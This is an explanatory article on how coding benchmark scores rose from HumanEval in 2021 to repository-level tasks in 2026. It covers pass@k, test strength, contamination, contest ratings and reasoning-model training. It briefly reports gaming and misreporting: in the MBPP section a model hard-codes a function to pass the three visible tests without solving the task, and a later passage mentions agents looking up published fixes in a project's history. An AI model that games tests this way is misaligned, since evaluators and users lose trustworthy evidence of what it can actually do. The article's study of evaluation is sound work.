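# How Coding Benchmark Scores Rose, from HumanEval (2021) to Repository-Level Software Engineering (2026)

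## What is a coding benchmark score, and how is it produced?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Every model attempts the same tasks, the same program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. In 2021 the tasks were mostly single functions of a few lines and exercises from programming websites. From 2023 on, researchers also built benchmarks from real bug reports and feature requests in large software projects, where a model has to find the code to change among hundreds or thousands of files.

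One model can get very different percentages on the same tasks, depending on how many attempts count and what tools it has, so a percentage means little without a description of how it was produced.

### Why graders run the code

Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing it with a reference answer. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. This works badly for code because any task has a huge number of correct programs. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) points out that renaming the variables is enough to give a correct program very little overlap with the reference. A wrong program can also score well, since changing one "<" to "<=" can break a program while leaving its text almost identical.

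*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) computed BLEU scores for programs known to be right or wrong, and the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) found that BLEU sometimes fell as correctness rose.

All three teams therefore ran the programs on chosen inputs and checked the outputs. Chen and colleagues argue that developers judge each other's code in much the same way, since new code usually has to pass tests before a project accepts it. However, a program can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to maintain, as Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*.

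### One function, from prompt to result

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. They wrote the problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and GitHub already held solutions to many public exercises.

In one of these problems, the model receives the line `def is_prime(n):` and a short English description asking for a function that returns true if a number is prime and false otherwise. The prompt also gives seven examples, including that 101 should return true and 1 should return false. The model writes the body of the function, and the evaluators cut off the text once it starts on something else, such as a second function. They then run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine from harmful code. Unit tests call the function with various inputs and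 compare the results with the correct ones. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. People call them hidden tests because the prompt doesn't include them, although anyone can download them with the dataset.

Chen and colleagues print eight programs that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote for this prompt. Three are correct. Three of the five wrong ones contain the same loop, which tries every divisor from 2 up to n−1 and returns true if none of them divides n. This works for every number from 2 upwards, but when n is 1 there are no divisors to try, so the function returns true even though 1 is not prime. One of the correct programs uses much the same loop but checks for 1 first. Another is quite different and tries only odd divisors up to the square root. The flawed program would have more text overlap with the first correct program than the second correct program does.

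A solution that passes only some of the tests gets no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of tests passed. On their introductory problems, the best model passed about 15% of the tests but fully solved about 4% of the problems. Later benchmarks mostly report the share of problems fully solved.

Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write a program that passes them without solving the task. In MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that Austin and colleagues built, the prompt includes all three tests. One task asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, an integer sequence. Only one of the three numbers in the tests, 383, is a Woodall number, and the model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. The team found that such cases were rare. Even hidden tests can miss a wrong program if there are too few of them. When *Is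 Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to HumanEval, almost all scores fell.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

With three correct programs out of eight, whether Codex "solved" the prime problem depends on how many tries count. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different program each time. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a problem. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues sample n programs per problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

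pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

which they then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains nothing that works. (If fewer than k programs failed, every handful contains a working one and the estimate is 1.)

Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the fraction of draws that contain only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures. That fraction is 1/12, so pass@5 is 11/12, or about 92%.

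Treating the 30% as the model's success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 83%, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. It is equivalent to drawing five programs from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a team that samples more programs can get a higher score for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal the true pass@k. Ten samples give a noisy estimate with either method, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem.

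The 30% and the 92% describe the same ten programs, so scores with different k cannot be compared. A rise from one model's pass@1 to another model's pass@100 is not evidence of progress. In real data, the largest model that Austin and colleagues tested solved about 58% of the MBPP problems with at least one of 80 samples, but only about 17% of its individual samples passed.

A high pass@100 is also useful only if someone can run the hidden tests and pick out the program that works. A programmer who wants one suggestion from a coding assistant usually has no such tests, so pass@1 is closer to ordinary use. Evaluators of contest programming sometimes use a number in between. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) allows at most ten submissions per problem, on the grounds that this is comparable to what human contestants do.

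### One repository task, from issue to resolve rate

Repository benchmarks still run the code, but they change what the model receives and what it submits. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task began as a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer had already resolved. The developer's contribution consists of a code change, called the reference patch, and new or altered tests, which the benchmark uses to grade the model.

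OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. According to the issue, calling the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The model gets the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages about 680,000 lines for the SymPy tasks. Without seeing the tests, it has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add.

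Two groups of tests then decide the outcome:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and must pass after it. Here the test calls `kernS` on the expression from the issue and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1).
- Pass-to-pass tests passed before the human fix and still passed after it. They check that the model's patch has not broken anything else.

Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests into these groups by running them once without the reference patch and once with it. They discarded every candidate task in which no test switched from failing to passing. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check code that the issue never mentions.

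To grade an answer, the evaluation program restores the old version of the code, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the model's patch and runs all the tests. A badly formatted patch gets one automatic repair attempt, and if it still cannot be applied, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the patch must pass every test in both groups, so one that fixes the bug but breaks another feature scores zero, the same as one that changes nothing. The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks whose patch passes all these tests. With one patch per task, it is the same as pass@1, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports it under both names.

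Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss that shows how strict this grading is. The task was to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx formatted one heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function, but wrote the new code as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

Hidden tests can unfairly reject good solutions here, a problem that rarely matters for single functions. If a test calls a new function by a name that isn't in the issue, a correct fix that uses another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests relied on newly introduced names. Deng and colleagues kept such tasks and added a list of requirements to the description, along with the expected names where necessary. Models tested on their benchmark therefore work from a fuller specification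 than a typical bug report.

### What a score belongs to

A model on its own cannot open files or run commands. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick some files, pasted them into the prompt and asked the model for the patch in one go. Most later evaluations use a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. Deng and colleagues used a scaffold called SWE-agent and let each model take up to 50 turns. The choice of scaffold can change the score a lot. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A score therefore measures a system, meaning a model together with its scaffold and its reasoning-effort setting (how much work the model may do before it answers).

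Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to rule out for tasks from public GitHub projects, since developers train models on the same code. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) limits contamination by continually adding new contest problems, so evaluators can pick ones published after a model's training ended.

Lookup happens later, during the test, when a system finds a published solution instead of working one out. The solution may be in the project's own change history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a new model, describes modifying the official SWE-Bench Pro environment so that agents could not find it there.

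A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval is saturated, with top models above 90% according to Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two between top models is a difference of two or three problems.

### The main benchmarks

Several datasets include training problems as well as test problems, so a dataset's total size can exceed the number of problems used for testing. Half of the APPS problems are for training. CodeContests has about 10,000 training problems, but *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) reports that the dataset's test set has only 165. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench. To select it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

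| Benchmark | Year | Unit of work | Number of tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | One Python function | 164 | Hidden unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average |
| MBPP | 2021 | One short Python function | 974, of which 500 for testing | Three tests per problem, shown in the prompt |
| APPS | 2021 | A function or whole program for a coding exercise | 10,000, of which 5,000 for testing | Test cases, 21.2 per test problem on average |
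| CodeContests | 2022 | A program for a contest problem | 165 for testing | Private tests, including generated ones |
| LiveCodeBench | 2024 | Contest problems, plus related tasks such as repairing code | Over 511, still growing | Test cases for written code, with problems sorted by release date |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | A patch for a GitHub issue | 2,294 | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | A patch for a GitHub issue | 500 | The same, on tasks that developers screened |
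| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | A larger patch, usually across several files | 1,865, of which 731 public | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests after human review |

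## How fast did models learn to write single functions?

In July 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. The best models scored above 90% in May 2024, and one reached 99% in April 2025. Part of that rise came from changes in how developers ran the benchmark, and its original tests also accepted a good deal of wrong code.

### Codex with one attempt and with a hundred

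Chen and colleagues started with models from the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI had not trained specifically to write code, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. Without this step, GPT models solved close to 0% of the problems. GPT-J, an open model whose training text was about 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%. The largest Codex model, which had 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), solved 28.8%.

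Training on code mattered more than size. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems, slightly more than GPT-J, which is 20 times larger. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, at 15.5%. A Codex model with 679 million parameters scored slightly higher.

Training on similar tasks also helped. Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 small problems from contest websites and open-source projects, dropped those that Codex never solved in 100 tries, and trained Codex on correct solutions to the rest. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems.

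With 100 attempts per problem, the original Codex found at least one working program for 72.3% of the problems, according to the paper's results table (70.2% in the abstract). This is much higher than its pass@1 of 28.8% because the model solved some problems only occasionally. Chen and colleagues print three example problems, on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last adds almost nothing to pass@1, but 100 attempts at it include at least one success about 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. For the middle example, success within 100 attempts is practically certain.

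So Codex could write a correct program for most HumanEval problems, but not reliably, and it was poor at identifying which of its programs were correct. When the team took 100 Codex-S programs for each problem and picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word), 44.5% of the picks passed. Using the hidden tests to pick would have given 77.5%. The model's ranking therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between the pass rates for one attempt and for a hundred.

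By 2023, even models far from the best had pass@100 scores close to 100%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* measured a pass@100 of 95.0% and a pass@1 of 52.0% for the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. Much of the later rise in pass@1 probably came from greater reliability on problems that models could already solve some of the time.

Codex was weakest on instructions with several steps. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple string operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. The researchers also wrote that a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course should be able to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

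MBPP followed in August 2021. Austin and colleagues at Google used it to test general language models with up to 137 billion parameters and no special training on code files. With a well-chosen prompt, the largest model solved 59.6% of the problems within 80 attempts at each. Further training on 374 MBPP problems added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

The wording of the problems made an even bigger difference. Paid workers had written them, and some were vague, such as a request to "count the number of squares in a rectangle". After the team cleaned up part of the dataset by hand, the share solved rose from 63% to 79% on 100 problems that appear in both versions.

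### From 29% to 99%

OpenAI later published many of its HumanEval results in *simple evals*, a public collection of test code and scores that it stopped updating for new models in July 2025. The table below combines these results with earlier figures. It dates each score by the model, though OpenAI ran some of the tests later.

| Model date | Model | Pass@1 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | OpenAI (Chen and colleagues) |
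| July 2021 | Codex-S | 37.7% | OpenAI (Chen and colleagues) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67% | OpenAI, as listed in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | 83.7% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.2% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 91.0% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | Anthropic, as listed in *simple evals* |
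| September 2024 | o1-preview | 92.4% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | 97.6% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |
| April 2025 | o4-mini, high effort | 99.3% | OpenAI (*simple evals*) |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, falls between Codex-S and GPT-4, with 48.1% by OpenAI's count.

GPT-4o has the first score above 90% in the table, but some systems built around older models passed 90% sooner. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*, from November 2023, lists 91% for Reflexion and 94.4% for LATS. Both methods call GPT-4 several times on the same problem and use feedback on earlier attempts to improve the answer, so their scores don't show what GPT-4 could do in one attempt.

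All the scores in the table come from the companies that built the models. The largest gain between neighbouring rows is 29 points, from Codex-S to GPT-4 over 20 months. The next largest, almost 17 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo over eight months, is much harder to interpret.

### GPT-4 and the choice of prompt

Around the end of May 2023, a programmer ran HumanEval on GPT-4 and got about 73%, compared with OpenAI's 67%. He guessed that his prompt was slightly better or that OpenAI had sampled the model's output more randomly. Other users replied that they had reached about 85% with different prompts.

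These were informal posts on social media, but published measurements were also higher than OpenAI's 67%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists both OpenAI's score and a second GPT-4 score of 82%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* reports 88.4%, using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 in June 2023, which may have raised scores in the later tests, but users had reported 85% before then.

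Similarly, GPT-3.5's score rose from below 50% to 74% when one user ran it through a text-completion interface instead of the chat interface.

OpenAI's 67% therefore measured GPT-4 with one prompt and setup, and it was well below what the model could do. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) still quotes 67.0% and calls it human-level performance.

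Users had already scored about 85% with the original GPT-4, more than the 83.7% that OpenAI later measured for the first GPT-4 Turbo. The 17-point gap between the two models in the table could therefore come entirely from the test setup.

Comparisons between OpenAI's own models in *simple evals* are safer, because OpenAI ran them with simple instructions and the same evaluation code. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also shared a system message, a standing instruction given before the task. Among these three, the score rose about 11 points, from 83.7% for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to 94.5% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. OpenAI lists the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "unknown". It also warns that results are sensitive to prompting and that prompts vary a lot across recent publications.

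Independent testing doesn't remove the problem, since the tester has to choose a prompt too. The programmer who got 73% said he had adjusted his prompt until his results roughly matched the published ones, so the match is little evidence that the published score was right.

### EvalPlus: the same problems with more tests

A model's score can understate its ability because of the prompt or overstate it because of weak tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a method for automatically adding tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to build HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval.

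For each problem, the team showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asked for difficult new ones, which gave about 30 inputs. A program then generated about 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team also wrote explicit conditions for a valid input, so that a function meant for positive numbers, for example, would not be tested on −5. They ran their own corrected reference solution on every input to get the right answers, and a model's program passes only if it gives the same outputs.

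The average number of tests rose from 9.6 to 764 per problem. (Chen and colleagues give 7.7 for the original; the higher average includes four problems with more than 100 tests each.)

In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep its elements in order. The program happened to pass the original tests, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

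The team tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%.

A uniform drop would have left comparisons between models intact, but some rankings changed:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
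| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 stayed first. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had been level with ChatGPT, moved two problems ahead, too small a lead to mean much.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. The team selected about 16 per problem, mainly ones that exposed incorrect programs from other models, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set. The original benchmark was missing a few difficult inputs for each problem.

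The team also found 18 faults in the reference solutions. Ten were logic errors, five were failures to handle unusual inputs, and three made the code too slow. In a function that checks dates, missing brackets made the reference solution reject 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests covered such a date.

HumanEval+ left more room for improvement than HumanEval. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists CodeTree, a multi-step system built on GPT-4o, at 94.5% on HumanEval and 86.0% on HumanEval+. But HumanEval+ used the same programming problems with stricter tests, so it was no closer to real software work.

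### Why HumanEval stopped being useful

With only 164 problems, small differences at the top are mostly noise. Suppose HumanEval is a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, and a model can solve 90% of that pool. The standard error of its score is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or about 2.3 percentage points, so scores anywhere from 85% to 95% would be unsurprising. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, at 91.0%, 92.0% and 92.4%, all fall well inside that range. (Comparing models on the same problems removes some of this noise, but a lead of one or two problems still proves very little.)

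In OpenAI's last results, published in *simple evals*, o3 at high effort scores 88.4% on HumanEval, 11 points below o4-mini, a smaller model from the same month. Yet o3 is ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. HumanEval scores alone would have misled someone comparing the two models' general ability.

The tasks were also too small to measure much of what programmers do at work. Chen and colleagues compared some of them to simple software interview questions. They don't require a model to navigate an existing project or change code that other code depends on. By 2024 the best models had little room left to improve on such tasks, and some of the late gains may reflect HumanEval problems in the training data. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) also call the early coding benchmarks saturated in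 *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues describe a workshop where participants still saw a use for benchmarks of about 200 examples as "smoke tests", quick checks that reveal major failures but can't rank good models.

Developers have largely stopped reporting HumanEval. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and only four gave a HumanEval score. The team rated 158 benchmarks on three measures, with roughly equal weight:

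- Discrimination: how far apart the models' scores are, and how many pairs of models differ by more than a small margin.
- Anti-saturation: how much room is left below the maximum, with stronger models counting for more and a small allowance for the recent trend.
- Impact: how many models report the benchmark, again with stronger models counting for more.

HumanEval ranked 113th and MBPP 129th, mainly because they are now little used. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, has even less room for improvement than HumanEval (0.115 against 0.167 on the anti-saturation measure) but ranked 16th, largely because it had reported scores for 61 models. The index includes HumanEval scores for only four models, so it is also weak evidence about the scores themselves. The developers' results above 90% are better evidence that HumanEval is saturated.

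Researchers still build other evaluations from the HumanEval and MBPP problems. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) uses them to start conversations in which a model must revise its code over several turns, and checks the results with the EvalPlus tests.

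## How did contest programming go from near zero to the level of the best humans?

In 2021, none of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on APPS fully solved any of its competition-level problems. In 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in a contest against twelve of the world's best competitive programmers, and an NVIDIA system outscored every human contestant on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics. Scores rose fastest from late 2024 on, after developers started training models to reason at length before answering. Some of these results come from live events, and others from contests that companies simulated on their own computers.

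### What a contest problem demands

The obvious program is correct for most HumanEval problems but usually too slow for contest problems, because contests set a time limit and their hidden tests include very large inputs.

A typical example is "Nile", from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Artifacts must cross a river in boats that each hold one or two. Sharing a boat is cheaper, but two artifacts can share only if their weights differ by at most D. The program must find the lowest total cost for many different values of D. With 100,000 artifacts and 100,000 values of D, working out the best pairing from scratch for each value would take at least ten billion steps.

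A fast solution sorts the artifacts by weight and handles the values of D from smallest to largest. As D grows, more neighbours become close enough to share, and small groups of artifacts merge into larger ones, so the program only has to update the groups that change. A group with an even number of artifacts can travel entirely in pairs, and an odd group leaves one over. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes a program by an OpenAI model that works this way and earned all 100 points. The problem statement doesn't mention groups, so a contestant has to find the idea, check that it always works and code it without mistakes.

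*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two best-known contests. At the IOI, contestants work alone on six problems worth 100 points each and can submit up to 50 programs per problem. Every problem has subtasks, which are easier versions that earn some of the points. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. Each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's total time, which breaks ties.

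### How researchers estimate a rating

Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests, gives its users ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In a contest, the expected score is the probability that A finishes above B, and it depends only on the difference between their ratings. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the result is 1/1.1, so A finishes above B about 91% of the time.

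Most published ratings of language models come from simulated contests. El-Kishky and colleagues gave their models the problems from 12 past contests and ran the resulting programs on the full tests. They then worked out where each model would have placed among the human contestants. A model's estimated rating is the one that makes its placements most likely, given the contestants' ratings.

The result depends on how the team scored the model. The team allowed ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed the full tests. Human contestants see only preliminary test results during the contest, so they can move on from a faulty program without knowing it. El-Kishky and colleagues expect this difference to have little effect, because the preliminary tests are usually strong and their model rarely needed many submissions.

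Time is harder to account for, because Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions and a model can work on all the problems at once. For each problem that o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved the problem with the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's actual speed on a large cluster of computers would have given it a higher rating. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another model, treats all programs as if the model had submitted them at the start of the contest, and warns that the resulting ratings may not be comparable with human ones.

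The choice of contests also affects how well a rating measures a model's ability. Codeforces holds Division 1 rounds for stronger users and Division 2 rounds for weaker ones. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the best models now do so well in Division 2 that their ratings there can be statistical outliers. If a model beats nearly everyone, its results show that it is better than the field but not by how much. El-Kishky and colleagues used Division 1 contests after their models had done very well on a validation set of mostly Division 2 problems. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended, a precaution LiveCodeBench also takes by using dated problems.

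### AlphaCode: a million programs, ten submissions

The first system to reach the level of an average contestant was AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022. Its model was rarely right on any single attempt, so the system produced a huge number of programs and then narrowed them down:

1. **Sample.** The model wrote up to a million programs for each problem. To get more variety, the team asked for programs in both Python and C++ and varied the problem tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
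2. **Filter.** The system ran every program on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those with wrong outputs. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands.
3. **Cluster.** A second model wrote new test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs for these, but the system could still group together the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
4. **Submit.** The system submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

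The third step works because correct programs always produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. A large group is therefore more likely to be correct, and submitting one program from each group avoids using several of the ten submissions on the same mistake.

In simulations of ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, with an estimated rating of 1238. AlphaCode 2, from December 2023, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, according to El-Kishky and colleagues. It used the same general approach, with up to a million candidate solutions and ten submissions per problem.

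General chatbots were much weaker. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of users. El-Kishky and colleagues reported a rating of 808 for GPT-4o, in the 11th percentile, even though it had scored above 90% on HumanEval, which tests writing single functions.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, reached a rating of 1258, and the full o1 reached 1673 after further training. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

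Contest problems suit this method because a computer can check the answers. In each step of the training procedure that Ficek and colleagues describe, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 64 problems, and a computer compiles and runs all 1,024 programs. A program gets a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning that led to the program. When all 16 attempts at a problem get the same reward, there is no contrast to learn from, so the model learns most from problems that it can solve some of the time.

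A model that answers immediately has to commit to an algorithm in its first lines of code. With a chain of thought, it can compare several ideas, try them on a small example and drop the ones that fail. The reward depends only on the final program, so training favours any habit of reasoning that leads to more correct programs. El-Kishky and colleagues report that when a solution was hard to verify, o3, the successor to o1, often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs and compared the outputs. They say this strategy emerged from training without anyone designing it.

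This reasoning takes a lot of text. Ficek and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, an open model, on the IOI 2025 problems, and it generated an average of about 86,000 tokens per attempt.

OpenAI's report doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Unlike GPT-4o in that comparison, o1 could run code while working on a problem. Graphs in the report show performance improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, but those are for competition mathematics.

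Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage on a small open model with 30 billion parameters. With one program per problem, the original model earned 21.7% of the points on IOI 2025. A short run of reinforcement learning alone raised its score to 24.9%. Training it instead to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model raised the score to 46.7%, and adding reinforcement learning brought it to 48.5%. By 2026, a developer could get most of the improvement by copying an existing model's reasoning, which may help explain why small open models caught up so quickly.

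### Hand-built strategies against o3

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. The system chose its submissions much as AlphaCode did. For each subtask, it generated 10,000 programs and 256 random test inputs, then grouped the programs by their outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

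The selection procedure raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating from 1807 to 2214. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests was enough to reach 2092. At the IOI, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 of 600 points, in the 49th percentile, whereas random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold, so the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal that the system failed to include among its 50.

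El-Kishky and colleagues then tested o3, which was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no hand-built contest strategy. An early version reached a Codeforces rating of 2724. By the rating formula, it would finish above the full o1-ioi system about 95% of the time. On the IOI 2024 problems, a later version generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. It scored 395.64, enough for gold, although the test took place after the competition.

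This shows that a gold-medal score didn't require an elaborate strategy, but such a strategy might still have helped o3, because the team didn't try the two together. On Codeforces, o3 also had help from a learned scoring function, which chose its ten submissions from 1,162 programs per problem. In the paper's per-problem results, o3 solved 73 of 102 problems. For each of 11 of those 73, ten randomly chosen programs would probably all have failed, and random selection would have solved about two of the 11 on average.

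Later systems went back to hand-built procedures and scored much higher with them. In each round of GenCorrect, Ficek and colleagues' method, the model writes up to 200 programs, the system submits ten that differ from each other, and the next round's prompt includes earlier programs and their scores. Five rounds raised the small model's IOI 2025 score from 291 to 468 out of 600, above the gold threshold of 438.3. *Solvita* (2026) describes an agent system that raised the estimated Codeforces ratings of three recent models by at least 150 points each.

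| Published | System | Estimated Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4o | 808 |
| February 2025 | o1-preview | 1258 |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1673 |
| February 2025 | o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 |
| February 2025 | o3, early version | 2724 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, without an agent loop | 2700–2850 |
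| May 2026 | The same three models with Solvita | 3000 or more |

All of these are estimates by developers or researchers, and only the five from February 2025 come from the same team. o3 and the 2026 models without an agent loop were tested under different conditions, so their similar ratings don't necessarily mean there was little progress. OpenAI selected o3's submissions from more than a thousand programs per problem, and the Solvita team used a mix of contests that included Division 2 rounds.

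El-Kishky and colleagues estimated that o3, with a rating of 2724, would rank among the top 200 active Codeforces users. The strongest people still did better, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, well above o3's share.

### The hardest problems

A single rating can hide complete failure on the hardest problems. LiveCodeBench Pro, which Zheng, Cheng and colleagues released in June 2025, therefore reports results by difficulty. It started with 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, and the team keeps adding more. Problems with a Codeforces difficulty above 3,000 count as Hard, and very few people can solve them during a contest. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require and examined the models' failed programs.

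In mid-2025, the best model solved 53% of the Medium problems and none of the Hard ones, with one attempt at each and no tools. The models did better on problems where the main difficulty was writing the code than on those that needed an original observation or a careful analysis of many cases.

These scores are consistent with o3's high rating. El-Kishky and colleagues used 12 contests, which included 24 problems with a difficulty of at least 3,000. With selection and ten submissions per problem, o3 solved three of the 24. Only about 1% of its individual programs for these problems were correct, so a test with one attempt per problem would also have given a score near zero.

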